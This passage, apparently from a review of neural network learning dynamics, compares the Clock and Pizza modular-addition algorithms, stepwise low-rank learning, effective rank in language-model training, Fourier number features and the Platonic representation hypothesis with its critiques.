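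Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues compared four architectures: MLPs that add the two embeddings, MLPs that concatenate them, and transformers with constant or trainable attention. They first looked for the directions in which the points vary most. In the concatenating MLP, four directions each accounted for about a quarter of the variation, as a torus requires. In examples of the other three architectures, two directions accounted for more than 99%. One of these examples was a network that Zhong and colleagues had published as a Clock, but it had the disc shape of a Pizza.

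They trained 703 networks for the statistical comparison. According to the appendix, this is the number for each architecture, although the main text could be read as giving the total. For each neuron, they found the input pair (a, b) that produces the largest activation. When the phases are equal, this maximum lies on the diagonal a = b, so its distance from the diagonal shows how far the phases differ. They compared the resulting distributions using the maximum mean discrepancy, which is zero for identical distributions.

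| Architectures compared | Location of largest activation | Gradient symmetricity |
|---|---|---|
| Constant and trainable attention | 0.03 | 0.78 |
| Adding MLP and trainable attention | 0.12 | 0.97 |
| Trainable attention and concatenating MLP | 0.17 | 1.24 |
| Adding and concatenating MLPs | 0.29 | 1.35 |

The two kinds of transformer are almost the same by the first measure, though the difference is statistically significant. They differ substantially as groups by the second measure, which Zhong and colleagues designed to separate them. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues are right that the second measure can't classify every individual network, because the two groups overlap. But their conclusion that the transformers are very close under all the measures doesn't fit their own figures.

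Finally, they trained 100 networks of each architecture at each of three depths and used persistent homology to count the holes in the shapes. A disc has no holes, a circle has one loop, and a torus has two independent loops around an enclosed space. In the first layer, most shapes were discs in the adding MLPs and both kinds of transformer, and tori in the concatenating MLPs. In later layers, all the architectures moved towards a circle, with one position for each answer. The method still classified some output shapes as discs, but all those the researchers checked by hand were rings with holes too small for it to detect.

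### What would count against each account?

Any two networks that add correctly fit the same description if it is abstract enough, such as "takes two numbers and returns their sum". A claim that all networks share an algorithm therefore means little until we know which possible networks it excludes.

The proposed map from a torus to a circle is close to this limit. It adds the angles of the two inputs, which is modular addition written in angles, so every network that represents its inputs and answers on circles and gets the answers right computes it by definition. The claim about the first layer is much more specific. If the phases of each neuron's two inputs are equal or independent, the layer's representation must be a disc or a torus, and it can't already be the Clock's circle, on which each position stands for one sum. A first layer whose activations depended only on a + b would refute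 this claim.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues probably go too far in concluding that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't occur naturally. In transformers with trainable attention, they found some first-layer neurons that combine the usual waves with a term that already depends on a + b, which they interpret as attention performing a weak version of the multiplication. The earlier experiment with a single circle is also hard to explain with a disc alone. On a disc, nearly opposite inputs land near the centre whatever their sum, yet the ordinary transformer handled them as accurately as other pairs. A mixture of both procedures would account for this, and Zhong and colleagues had already suggested that hybrids exist.

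The approximate remainder theorem rules out less than it first appears to, because the definition sets no upper limit on the size of an approximate coset. On a thirteen-hour clock, an approximate coset can contain every hour. But a neuron that responded to exactly the hours 0, 1, 3 and 9 would contradict the account, because no fixed step around the clock visits those four hours in a row. A first layer in which many neurons mixed several frequencies would also contradict it. McCracken and colleagues found secondary frequencies in narrow networks, and these became rarer as the networks got wider.

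However, a neuron with a single frequency is a neuron that belongs to a single irrep, which earlier accounts also predict. The logarithmic number of frequencies is a more distinctive prediction, but one-layer MLPs with one-hot inputs violate it. McCracken and colleagues accept this and limit the prediction to networks with trainable embeddings or more than one hidden layer. This limit is reasonable, but nobody can explain why the pattern holds only in those networks.

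The neurons in networks without circular embeddings may still fit the general description, because those embeddings could consist of a few frequencies. The looping curves that Zhong and colleagues saw resemble Lissajous curves, which come from plotting waves of different frequencies against one another and can fail a test for circles.

Whether the networks share an algorithm thus depends on how much detail the definition of "algorithm" includes. Those with trainable embeddings generally combine a small number of frequencies and score candidates by angle, but they differ in how they multiply. Removing all but one circle makes a Pizza fail on particular pairs of inputs, while a Clock still works equally well on all pairs. This difference doesn't matter for predicting how many frequencies a new network will use, but it does matter for predicting which inputs will fail after part of the network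 is removed.

### Longer products

With more than two elements, networks can use the same irreps in clearly different algorithms. Marchetti and colleagues show why a two-layer network becomes so wide in this case. All the inputs enter its neurons at once, so it has to extract the product of k quantities from powers of their sums. For three quantities, this takes four cubes:

$$24xyz=(x+y+z)^3-(x+y-z)^3-(x-y+z)^3+(x-y-z)^3 .$$

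Each further quantity doubles the number of terms. Algebraists have proved that any formula of this type needs at least $2^{k-1}$ terms, so the exponential growth is unavoidable for neurons that raise their input to the kth power.

A network can escape it by multiplying in stages, because the way we bracket a product doesn't change the result. Marchetti and colleagues construct two such networks from copies of a two-layer network that multiplies pairs. The recurrent version keeps a running product and multiplies it by one new element at each step:

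$$((g_1g_2)g_3)g_4\cdots$$

The deep version multiplies neighbouring pairs in its first layer, pairs of those results in the next, and so on:

$$(g_1g_2)(g_3g_4)\cdots$$

On a 59-hour clock with eight inputs, the two-layer construction needs 33,408 neurons. The recurrent network needs 174, which it reuses at each of seven steps, and the deep network needs 1,218 across three layers. For groups in general, the recurrent network's width grows at most in proportion to |G|^{3/2} and doesn't depend on the length of the product.

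Both constructions process each irrep separately. In the recurrent network, the matrix that carries information from one step to the next is block-diagonal when the neurons are sorted by irrep, so neurons devoted to different irreps never pass information to each other. All three networks therefore use exactly the same features but perform the multiplications in different orders.

These proofs show that efficient networks exist, but training might not find them. The evidence that training can find them comes from the recurrent networks that learned irreps one at a time on pairs of clocks. Their step-to-step matrices became approximately block diagonal, as in the construction. Marchetti and colleagues call this partial evidence and say that much more would be needed to show that training finds such solutions reliably. Pairs of clocks also form a commutative group, so the experiment can't test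 whether training favors small irreps.

Liu and colleagues (2022) showed that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can handle sequences of any length if the underlying algebra is solvable, meaning roughly that it can be built up step by step from commutative parts. Marchetti and colleagues cite this result and expect similar shortcuts to exist for products in solvable groups. The cyclic and dihedral groups and $S_4$ are solvable, but $A_5$ and $S_5$ are not. A transformer might therefore learn different algorithms for long products in $S_4$ and $S_5$, even if it used irreps in both. It isn't known when training would produce such a shortcut rather than multiplication in stages.

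## Does learning start with low-dimensional structure outside group tasks?

Outside group tasks, there are no irreps to check, and "low-dimensional" usually means low rank or few active directions. The rank of a weight matrix is the number of independent directions in its output. A layer has few active directions if most of the variation in its activations lies along a few axes. Both measures differ from the dimension of an irrep, so they give only indirect evidence about whether networks prefer small irreps.

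### Linear networks learn the strongest directions first

A two-layer linear network has no activation function, so it can compute only linear maps. Its training is still nonlinear because its two weight matrices multiply each other. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved the equations for this training exactly for a convenient class of starting weights.

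The data enter through the matrix of correlations between inputs and correct outputs. A singular value decomposition splits this matrix into pairs of directions, one in the input and one in the output, each with a strength s called its singular value. Suppose that the inputs are uncorrelated with equal variance, and that the starting weights already line up with these pairs and are equally large in both layers. Each pair then evolves separately. If u is the strength that the network has learned so far,

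$$\tau\frac{du}{dt}=2u\,(s-u),$$

where τ sets the unit of time. While u is small, it grows exponentially at a rate proportional to s, and it levels off when it reaches s.

The table shows two pairs with strengths 3 and 1, both starting at u = 0.000001, with τ = 1. The loss is half the sum of the squared gaps between u and s.

| Time | Strong direction (target 3) | Weak direction (target 1) | Loss |
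|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 5.00 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.00005 | 4.55 |
| 3 | 2.87 | 0.0004 | 0.51 |
| 5 | 3.00 | 0.02 | 0.48 |
| 7 | 3.00 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 3.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Between times 3 and 5, the network computes a map that is almost exactly rank one, and the loss barely changes. Saxe and colleagues found that their formula also approximates linear networks that start from small random weights. It also worked reasonably well for a network with tanh neurons on the same task, though they warn that this probably depends on the problem.

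Kunin and colleagues recover the same behaviour with AGF by treating directions, rather than neurons, as dormant or active, because rotating the hidden neurons of a linear network doesn't change its output. A dormant direction's highest utility is half the largest singular value of the correlation between the inputs and the remaining error. The network therefore adds one rank at a time, and at each plateau it has the best fit possible for its rank. For correlated inputs, they conjecture the exact loss levels and waiting times, and their simulations support the conjecture.

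An attention-only linear transformer follows a similar rule when it learns to do linear regression from examples in its input. The network receives N pairs (x, y), where y is a weighted sum of the entries of x, and must predict y for a new x. The weights change from one task to the next, so the network can't memorise them. Kunin and colleagues show that its attention heads learn the principal components of x, the directions in which x varies most, from the largest variance to the smallest. For N = 31 and two components with variances 2 and 1, their formula gives a loss that falls from 1.5 to 0.57 and then to 0.13. The final loss approaches zero as N grows. Halving a component's variance quadruples the minimum wait before the network learns it.

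A linear network that starts from small weights learns the strongest directions first, even when they form a larger block than the weaker ones. Suppose a task has ten directions of strength 3 and one of strength 1. The ten grow at the same rate, so the network learns them together and goes from rank zero to rank ten before it learns the single direction. This follows from a theorem about tied largest singular values in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025). Results on linear networks therefore can't confirm the effect seen in the group tasks, where dimension affects the order even when all irreps are equally strong in the encoding.

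### Adding units one at a time

Zhang and colleagues extend the idea of stepwise learning to nonlinear networks by defining simplicity as the number of units a network effectively uses. This number is the rank for a linear network, the number of kinks in the function for a ReLU network, the number of kernels (small filters that slide across an image) for a convolutional network, and the number of heads for an attention layer.

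A wide network can behave like a narrow one for a long time because gradient flow can keep some of its units redundant or inactive. Two neurons with identical weights receive identical gradients, so they stay identical. In many architectures, a unit whose weights are all zero also stays at zero. Zhang and colleagues prove that every resting point of a narrow network reappears in wider networks of the same type, usually as a saddle point. Training from small weights can therefore pass close to the best one-unit solution, then the best two-unit solution, and so on.

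They identify two causes of the steps. In linear networks, the data make some directions grow faster than others. In networks whose units are quadratic in their input weights, such as linear attention, the unit with the largest random starting value grows faster than the rest. The two kinds of network should therefore respond differently to changes in the setup, and simulations confirmed this. Widening a linear network barely changed its loss curve, while adding attention heads shortened the plateaus, because the largest starting values are then closer together. Making all the singular values equal removed every plateau after the first from the linear network, but not from the attention model.

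The results on resting points cover many architectures, but the analysis of training covers only two-layer networks with linear or quadratic units, and parts of it are heuristic. Tanh networks probably don't learn in steps in general. Tanh is almost linear near zero, so the weights first become rank one, as in a linear network. But a tanh network with rank-one weights isn't equivalent to one with a single neuron, so nothing keeps it near the one-unit solution. Adding one unit is also a different step from learning one more irrep, since a group network may need dozens of neurons for a single irrep.

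The order of learning can also depend on whether the task has easy intermediate steps. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD Learning on Neural Networks*, study target functions that depend on only a few of d input coordinates. They define a function's leap as, roughly, the largest number of new coordinates that a network has to discover at once. The function x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ has leap 1 because each term adds one coordinate to the previous term, while the product x₁x₂x₃ alone has leap 3. They conjecture that training time grows as d to the power of the leap, or as d² if the leap is smaller than 2. With 100 coordinates, this gives about 10,000 steps for the first function and a million for the second, ignoring constants. They prove a version of the conjecture for one class of functions and two-layer networks, under extra assumptions about the training procedure. Both functions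 involve the same three directions, so we can't predict from dimension alone how quickly a network will find them.

### What happens in deep ReLU networks?

In a deep network, some layers could have low rank while others don't. Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, studied fully connected ReLU networks without biases (constants added to a neuron's sum) that start from small random weights. As in two-layer networks, the weights change direction before they grow much, and leave the saddle point at zero along an escape direction. They escape faster along some directions than others.

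Bantzis and colleagues prove that along the fastest escape direction, layers further from the input are closer to rank one. The share of layer ℓ's squared weights that lies outside its strongest direction is at most

$$\frac{8c}{\sqrt{\ell}-c}\qquad\text{for }\ell>c^2,$$

where c depends on the data and on the escape speed. The same limit applies to the layer's activations, and to how much the ReLU changes them.

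This guarantee is weak at ordinary depths. If the fastest escape has half the maximum speed allowed by the size of the data and the initial error, c is about 2.35, and the limit drops below 100% only after layer 449. A second result is more informative for realistic networks. With the same speed and 28 layers, at least half of the layers must have activations with no more than about 10% of their squared size outside one direction, though the result doesn't identify which layers.

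The experiments show a stronger effect than the theorem guarantees. Bantzis and colleagues trained a six-layer network on the MNIST handwritten digits. After it left the first saddle point, every layer had one dominant singular value, most clearly in layers 4 to 6. A second dominant value appeared towards the end of training.

The first layers don't always have rank one, even along the fastest escape direction. Bantzis and colleagues constructed a counterexample with eight evenly spaced points on a circle and alternating targets of 1 and −1. For a three-layer network, the fastest escape direction with rank one in every layer has a speed of 0.414, but a direction with a rank-two first layer has a speed of 0.5. Wider networks found the faster, higher-rank direction more often, so a preference for fast escape can work against low rank.

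Everything after the first escape remains conjecture. Bantzis and colleagues expect wide networks to find the fastest escape direction and the low-rank layers to stay low-rank until the next saddle point. They also propose that each later step raises the bottleneck rank, the smallest number of intermediate values through which the network's function can pass.

### Large starting weights remove the steps

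All these results assume small or specially arranged starting weights. With large random weights, or in extremely wide networks, training often enters the kernel, or lazy, regime. The weights then change so little that the hidden representation stays almost fixed, and the network learns mainly by recombining features it had at the start. *From Lazy to Rich* (Dominé, Anguita and colleagues, 2024) derives exact solutions for linear networks between this regime and the feature-learning one. In these solutions, the outcome depends on the relative size of the weights in the two layers as well as their overall size.

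The earlier example with two directions shows why. Let a be the weight from an input direction into the hidden layer and b the weight from there to the output, so that u = ab. In general,

$$\tau\frac{du}{dt}=(a^2+b^2)\,(s-u).$$

If a and b are equal, the factor in front is 2u, which gives the earlier equation. Suppose instead that both directions start with a = 10 and b = 0. Gradient flow keeps a² − b² at 100, so the factor stays close to 100 throughout training. Both directions reach half their target strength at time 0.007, although one target is three times the other. There is no plateau and no rank-one stage, and the first-layer weights grow by less than 0.05%.

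The change from one regime to the other is gradual. When Zhang and colleagues increased the scale of the random starting weights, the plateaus became shorter, but at intermediate scales the networks still learned solutions of roughly increasing complexity. Large starting weights can also produce steps if they have low rank, because the network then behaves like a narrow one. Even a wide network can learn features if its starting weights are small enough.

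### Simple statistics come before complex ones

The best evidence that networks trained on photographs or text learn some things before others concerns the statistics of the data. In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) tested whether networks first use the average of each input value, then the correlations between pairs of values, and only later more complicated patterns.

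In one experiment, researchers edited images of one class so that their averages and pairwise correlations matched those of another class, while changing the images as little as possible. A network that relies on these simple statistics should assign an edited image to the new class. Random guessing among ten classes would give this answer 10% of the time, and a network that recognises the original object should give it less often. On CIFAR-10, ConvNeXt image classifiers assigned more than 40% of the edited images to the new class after 1,024 of 65,536 training steps. This share fell later in training, often to below 10%.

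Belrose and colleagues also tested Pythia, a family of language models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters and published checkpoints from throughout training. For text, the corresponding statistics are the frequencies of single tokens (words or parts of words), of pairs of tokens, and so on. They generated artificial text that matched these frequencies in real text but was otherwise random. The models first became good at predicting text based on single-token frequencies, and slightly later at predicting text based on pairs. In both cases, the loss reached a low point between steps 64 and 256, rose until about step 1,024, and then fell again. Belrose and colleagues attribute the second fall to in-context learning, in which a model picks up the statistics of a passage as it reads. Different random seeds produced almost the same curves, so the order seems much more consistent than the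 order in which small networks trained on group tasks learn irreps.

Learning simpler statistics first does not imply learning lower-dimensional representations first. The pairwise correlations between the pixel values of a 64 × 64 colour image form a matrix with about 150 million entries, and a table of token pairs is even larger for a typical vocabulary. A network could learn such statistics with either a low-rank or a high-rank representation.

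### Representation dimension falls, rises and falls again

Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, measured dimension directly. They took the final layer's activations at the last token of many text passages and calculated how much of the variance lies along each principal axis. If $p_i$ is the share on axis i, the effective rank is

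$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Big).$$

Two axes with equal variance give an effective rank of 2. If one has 90% of the variance and the other 10%, the effective rank is 1.38.

They applied this measure to checkpoints of the OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters and of Pythia models with up to 12 billion. The loss fell almost steadily, but the effective rank went through three phases. It collapsed at the start of training, while the learning rate was still increasing, then expanded two- to threefold, and finally shrank as the variance became concentrated on fewer axes. Other layers showed the same pattern. In the largest OLMo-2 model they tracked, the effective rank may have gone through more rounds of expansion and contraction late in training.

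Models in the first phase, which looks like a low-dimensional start, produce repetitive text that ignores its context. Most of the learning takes place later, as the dimension expands and then contracts. During the expansion, the Pythia models' predictions came to resemble those of a simple model that looks up the longest matching phrase in the training data, and the resemblance peaked late in that phase. Accuracy on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, improved during both the expansion and the contraction, while accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, rose mostly during the contraction.

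The initial collapse may also depend on random initialisation. *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold* (2026) compares two 28-layer models as they learn to process time series. The randomly initialised model quickly fell to a low effective rank in almost every layer. The other model had already learned language, and its average effective rank fell only moderately on the same data, with an increase in the middle layers. Random weights spread activations over many directions before training, so a fall in effective rank partly reflects the loss of this spread. Theories of small networks instead concern the rank of the function learned so far, which starts at zero and can only rise at first.

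Li and colleagues reproduced the three phases in a small linear model trained with the loss that language models use. The contraction appeared only when some answers were much more common than others and the representation had fewer dimensions than there were possible answers. Both conditions hold for language models. With squared error, the usual loss in theories of stepwise learning, the dimension rose and then levelled off. That choice of loss may be why these theories don't predict the contraction.

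A low effective rank also doesn't mean that a model needs only a few directions. Li and colleagues removed directions from the final representations and measured accuracy on SciQ:

| Model | All directions | Without the top 10 | Only the top 10 | Only the top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion | 83.8% | 84.9% | 22.5% | 31.8% |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion | 89.6% | 89.3% | 20.2% | 32.7% |
| OLMo-2, 7 billion | 97.0% | 96.6% | 15.5% | 30.8% |

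The ten directions with the most variance were neither sufficient nor necessary for this task. The many lower-variance directions held what the models had learned about science questions.

Post-training also changes the dimension. In an 8-billion-parameter model, fine-tuning on example answers and on human preferences raised the effective rank, while reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers lowered it. All these links between dimension and ability are correlations, as Li and colleagues acknowledge.

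### Different measures can disagree

The same representation can count as high-dimensional or low-dimensional, depending on the measure. A curve that winds through many directions can have a high effective rank, but its intrinsic dimension, the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on it, is still one. *IdEst* (2026) compares the two measures across pretrained models and finds that more accurate models tended to have a higher effective rank (a correlation of 0.49) and a lower intrinsic dimension (−0.74). Some such measures may also change when one rewrites a network in different internal coordinates, even though its outputs stay the same (*Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*, 2026).

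Measurements of intrinsic dimension during training are also mixed. According to *Less is More* (2025), local intrinsic dimension dropped in grokking experiments when accuracy on unseen examples rose, so it fell late in training rather than starting low. *Shaping Latent Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports the intrinsic dimension of each layer at five checkpoints of a language model with 8 billion parameters. At all five, it rose through the early layers, peaked in the middle-to-deep layers and declined towards the output, so this pattern was already present at the first checkpoint.

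Effective rank is also an imperfect guide to how well a model performs. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) examines 108 small language models trained with different settings. The effective rank of the matrix that turns final activations into token scores helped predict performance but didn't determine it.

### Finding a simple solution can take a complex representation

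A network may need more dimensions to find a solution than to represent it. *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (Singh, De Llanza and Buckley, 2026) analyses sparse parity, in which the answer is the product of k out of D inputs, each 1 or −1. Once the relevant inputs are known, a number of neurons proportional to k is enough to compute the answer, however large D is. But before training, the network has no information about which inputs matter, and any single neuron's gradient contains only a weak signal about them.

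Singh and colleagues measure the starting representation by its effective width, the number of independent directions needed to approximate all its neurons' outputs. They prove that if this width is too small for the precision of the gradients, noise can hide every difference between the possible targets, and the network can't make progress. For starting weights that are all positive, the requirement is roughly

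$$\text{effective width}\times\text{number of fresh examples}\approx D^{\,k-1},$$

up to logarithms and factors that depend on k. With D = 100 and k = 3, the product is about 10,000. A representation with an effective width of 100 would need on the order of 100 examples, and one with a width of 10 would need about 1,000.

More data can therefore replace a wide representation, so a complex start is useful but not strictly necessary. The result is also compatible with the low-rank theorems, because it concerns the variety of features available before learning, while those theorems describe the first changes that training makes. A network could start with thousands of different random features and still change along a single direction in its first training step.

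## Do large networks trained on natural data learn the same representations?

Language models from different families represent numbers with waves that have the same few periods, much as small networks represent the elements of a cyclic group. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) studied GPT-2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, after fine-tuning it to add numbers up to 260. They measured each layer's contribution to the score of each possible answer, then applied a Fourier transform across those answers. They found some slow waves and strong fast ones with periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10.

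For 15 + 93, a wave with period 2 favours even answers, one with period 10 favours answers ending in 8, and the slow waves favour answers close to 108. Zhou and colleagues tested whether the model depends on these waves by filtering out either the slow ones or the fast ones (periods up to about 10). Without filtering, accuracy was 99.7%.

| Waves removed | From attention layers | From MLP layers | From both |
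|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Fast | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

The MLP layers therefore mainly estimate the size of the answer, and the attention layers mainly determine its last digit.

The fast waves come from pretraining on text. When Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2-XL on addition from scratch, it did not develop them. It reached 94.4% accuracy, and its wrong answers were often off by one. The smaller GPT-2 reached only 54% accuracy from scratch, but 100% with all five seeds when they gave it fixed embeddings from a pretrained model.

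Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found similar waves in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B. They modelled each number from 0 to 99 as a point on a generalised helix, which combines a straight line with circles of periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, they gave it a sum with the wrong first number, replaced that number's hidden state with the helix's approximation of the right one, and measured how much the right answer's score rose. It rose by 7.21 with the helix, 8.34 with the real hidden state, and 6.13 with an approximation using the nine directions of greatest variance, which has as many components as the helix. For multiplication by 1.5, however, the greatest-variance directions did better than the helix, so the helix probably isn't the whole representation.

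They also found a helix for a + b at the position where the model answers, and concluded that all three models use the Clock algorithm. That conclusion is less well supported, because finding helices for both the inputs and the sum doesn't distinguish the Clock algorithm from the Pizza algorithm.

These results are relevant to universality but not to the preference for small irreps, because all irreps of a cyclic group have the same complex dimension.

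### Shared periods without shared structure

*Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) compared the number embeddings of eight models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 families. The 63 strongest frequencies were the same in all eight. This agreement didn't appear for randomly chosen pieces of words.

Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in an even wider range of systems, including transformers, newer recurrent networks and classical word embeddings. But they also found the same peaks in a count of how often each number occurs in the training text, presumably because people write round numbers more often than others. A network that had learned only which numbers are common could therefore show the same periods as one that had learned to separate numbers by their last digit.

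To tell these apart, they trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to read a number's remainder from its embedding. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, a transformer scored 85 for the remainder after division by 10, and a newer recurrent network called Gated DeltaNet scored 78. An LSTM, an older type of recurrent network, scored at chance, although it had trained on the same text and its period-10 waves were stronger than the transformer's.

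For example, suppose a network places even numbers at 0 on a line and odd numbers at 1, so a threshold at ½ separates them. If it instead shifts each successive pair of numbers one step further than the last, the numbers 0 to 5 land at 0, 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3. Odd numbers are still one step higher on average, so the wave with period 2 is as strong as before, but no threshold separates odd from even.

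Fu and colleagues then replaced every number in the training text with a random draw from the overall distribution of numbers. The peaks remained, but the probes' accuracy fell to chance. Architecture also mattered, since the LSTM's embeddings became separable after the researchers added residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output.

They also trained transformers directly on addition. With sums of up to three digits, where each number is a single token, the frequencies varied with the seed and the optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes). With nine-digit numbers, which the model has to add in blocks of three digits, two different optimisers both produced periods of 2, 5 and 10. In base 15, the numbers became separable by their remainders after division by 3, 5 and 15, but in base 16 the frequencies were arbitrary. Networks thus learned the same frequencies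 when the task favoured particular ones. Addition modulo 113 favours none, and the frequencies learned for it also varied between seeds.

### Do single neurons and dictionary features recur?

A stricter form of universality requires individual neurons to match across networks. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) compares models that differ only in their random seed, because this is the smallest possible change and so helps bound the similarity to expect after larger changes. It counts a neuron as universal if neurons in the other models respond to the same inputs.

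*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) follows universal neurons through the training of five models. They appeared early and became more common, especially in deeper layers. Of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint, over 80% were still universal at later ones. Removing universal neurons significantly increased the loss, so they matter to the models' predictions.

Single neurons may be the wrong units to compare, because a network can spread one feature over many of them. Researchers often use a sparse autoencoder instead, a second network that learns a large dictionary of features and reconstructs each activation as a combination of a few of them. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained several sparse autoencoders on the same activations from Llama 3 8B, with different random seeds. With dictionaries of about 131,000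 features, only 30% were shared. The overlap also depended on the type of autoencoder.

This shows that the tool itself varies, not that language models differ, because there was only one language model. If researchers compared two language models through such dictionaries, they could find large differences even if the models were identical.

The features that don't recur may still span a shared subspace. Suppose a network's activations spread evenly over a plane. One autoencoder might describe them with a horizontal and a vertical direction, and another with two diagonals, but both pairs span the same plane. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, showed this effect in a synthetic model where they knew the true features. In real models, they found that the stable features carried most of the information needed to reconstruct activations and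 predict text, while removing an unstable one had little effect. Group networks can similarly use different directions within the same irrep.

The random seed can affect a language model's predictions as well as its features. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-token probabilities of models trained with different random seeds. After an initial uniform phase, their predictions quickly became more alike, then moved sharply apart, and later slowly converged again. Larger models reconverged faster, and the smaller ones never reconverged.

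### Comparing whole representation spaces

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes the most ambitious form of universality, that networks trained on different kinds of data and for different tasks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Images and captions both record the same world, so a model trained on either should come to reflect that world. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so models that can do many tasks have less room to differ. Larger models are also more likely to reach the best representation, if one exists.

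The coordinates of two networks don't correspond, so Huh and colleagues compared which inputs each network places close together. Suppose we give an image model four photographs and a language model their captions, and each model places its four inputs on a line.

| | Cat | Dog | Car | Bus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image model | 0 | 1 | 10 | 12 |
| Language model | 0 | 3 | 100 | 101 |

In both models, the cat and the dog are each other's nearest neighbours, and so are the car and the bus. The mutual nearest-neighbour score, which is the average share of neighbours that the models have in common, is therefore 1, even though the distances differ. The cat and the dog are half as far apart as the car and the bus in the image model, but three times as far apart in the language model.

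Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the similarities between all pairs of inputs, so it does depend on distances. With one coordinate per model, it equals the squared correlation between the two rows, which is 0.98 here. This value mostly reflects the wide gap between animals and vehicles. Both measures can therefore be high even when the finer arrangement of the inputs differs between the models.

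Huh and colleagues compared 78 image models and found that those that did well on more tasks were more likely to place the same images close together. They then compared image models with language models on 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia, measuring how many of each input's ten nearest neighbours the two models shared. The better a language model predicted text, the more neighbours it shared with the image models.

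Agreement was modest despite the clear trend. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) later reported a score of 0.135 between the image model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA on the same kind of data. This means the two models shared an average of 1.35 of each item's ten nearest neighbours, compared with about 0.1 by chance. Huh and colleagues don't expect perfect agreement, since different senses capture different information (touch conveys shape but not colour).

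*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but says researchers don't agree on what the models are converging to. Critics have mostly asked whether the trend still appears with better measurement.

### Correcting for model size

Larger models can appear more similar for reasons unrelated to what they learned. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two. First, the CKA of unrelated representations rises with the number of dimensions they occupy. A formula in *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives a CKA of about 0.10 for two models with an effective dimension of 100 on 1,024 randomly matched inputs, and 0.29 if the effective dimension is 300. Second, researchers usually report the best match between any two layers, and deeper models have more pairs of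 layers, which raises the best score expected by chance.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both by shuffling the captions and repeating the whole calculation, including the search for the best layers. If s is the original score and c is a high threshold that shuffled data rarely exceed, the calibrated score is

$$\frac{s-c}{1-c},$$

or zero if s is below c. Before calibration, CKA had a correlation of 0.86 with the language models' ability, which fell to 0.45 afterwards. For nearest neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models converge on which inputs are close to one another, but not on the overall geometry, and call this the Aristotelian hypothesis.

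The calibration can cause its own problems. For example, if the original score rises from 0.30 to 0.40 between two models while the threshold rises from 0.10 to 0.30, the calibrated score falls from 0.22 to 0.14. Shi and colleagues found that the threshold depends on the layers with the highest chance score, which may not be the layers that match best. They measured the rank correlation between CKA and language model size in four model families. A correlation of 1 means that CKA always rises with size.

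| Language models | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When they calibrated CKA at a fixed layer instead, the trend kept its original direction in all four families. They therefore consider global convergence an open question. The fixed-layer result isn't decisive either. It used the preprocessing of Huh and colleagues, which limits extreme activation values before scaling. When Shi and colleagues skipped this step and only scaled the activations to equal length, the trend for BLOOMZ at middle depth changed from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA, and from 0.84 to −0.92 for nearest neighbours. The families are also small, with three model sizes each for LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA.

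### Correcting for sample size

In a small collection of pictures, two models may pick the same nearest neighbour only because the collection has nothing closer. Koepke and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a car. In a larger collection, an image model may pick another car in the same pose, while a language model picks a caption about the same make of car, so the models no longer agree even though both choices are sensible.

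When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the collection from 1,024 to 15 million pictures, the score for DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA fell from 0.135 to 0.008. On a million pictures, better language models no longer had clearly higher scores. When they instead set the number of neighbours to about 1% of the collection, the score stayed stable and better language models again scored higher. They conclude that image and language models share broad categories, but not a fine arrangement within them.

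As Shi and colleagues reply, looking for ten neighbours in a larger collection is a stricter test, so at least part of the drop reflects the change of scale. But in their own measurements, the size of the drop depends on which models are compared. As the collection doubled, the score typically fell by about a third for an image model paired with a language model and by about 14% for two image models. It barely changed for copies of Pythia-410M trained with different seeds. Networks with the same architecture and data therefore agree at a fine scale where image and language models mostly don't.

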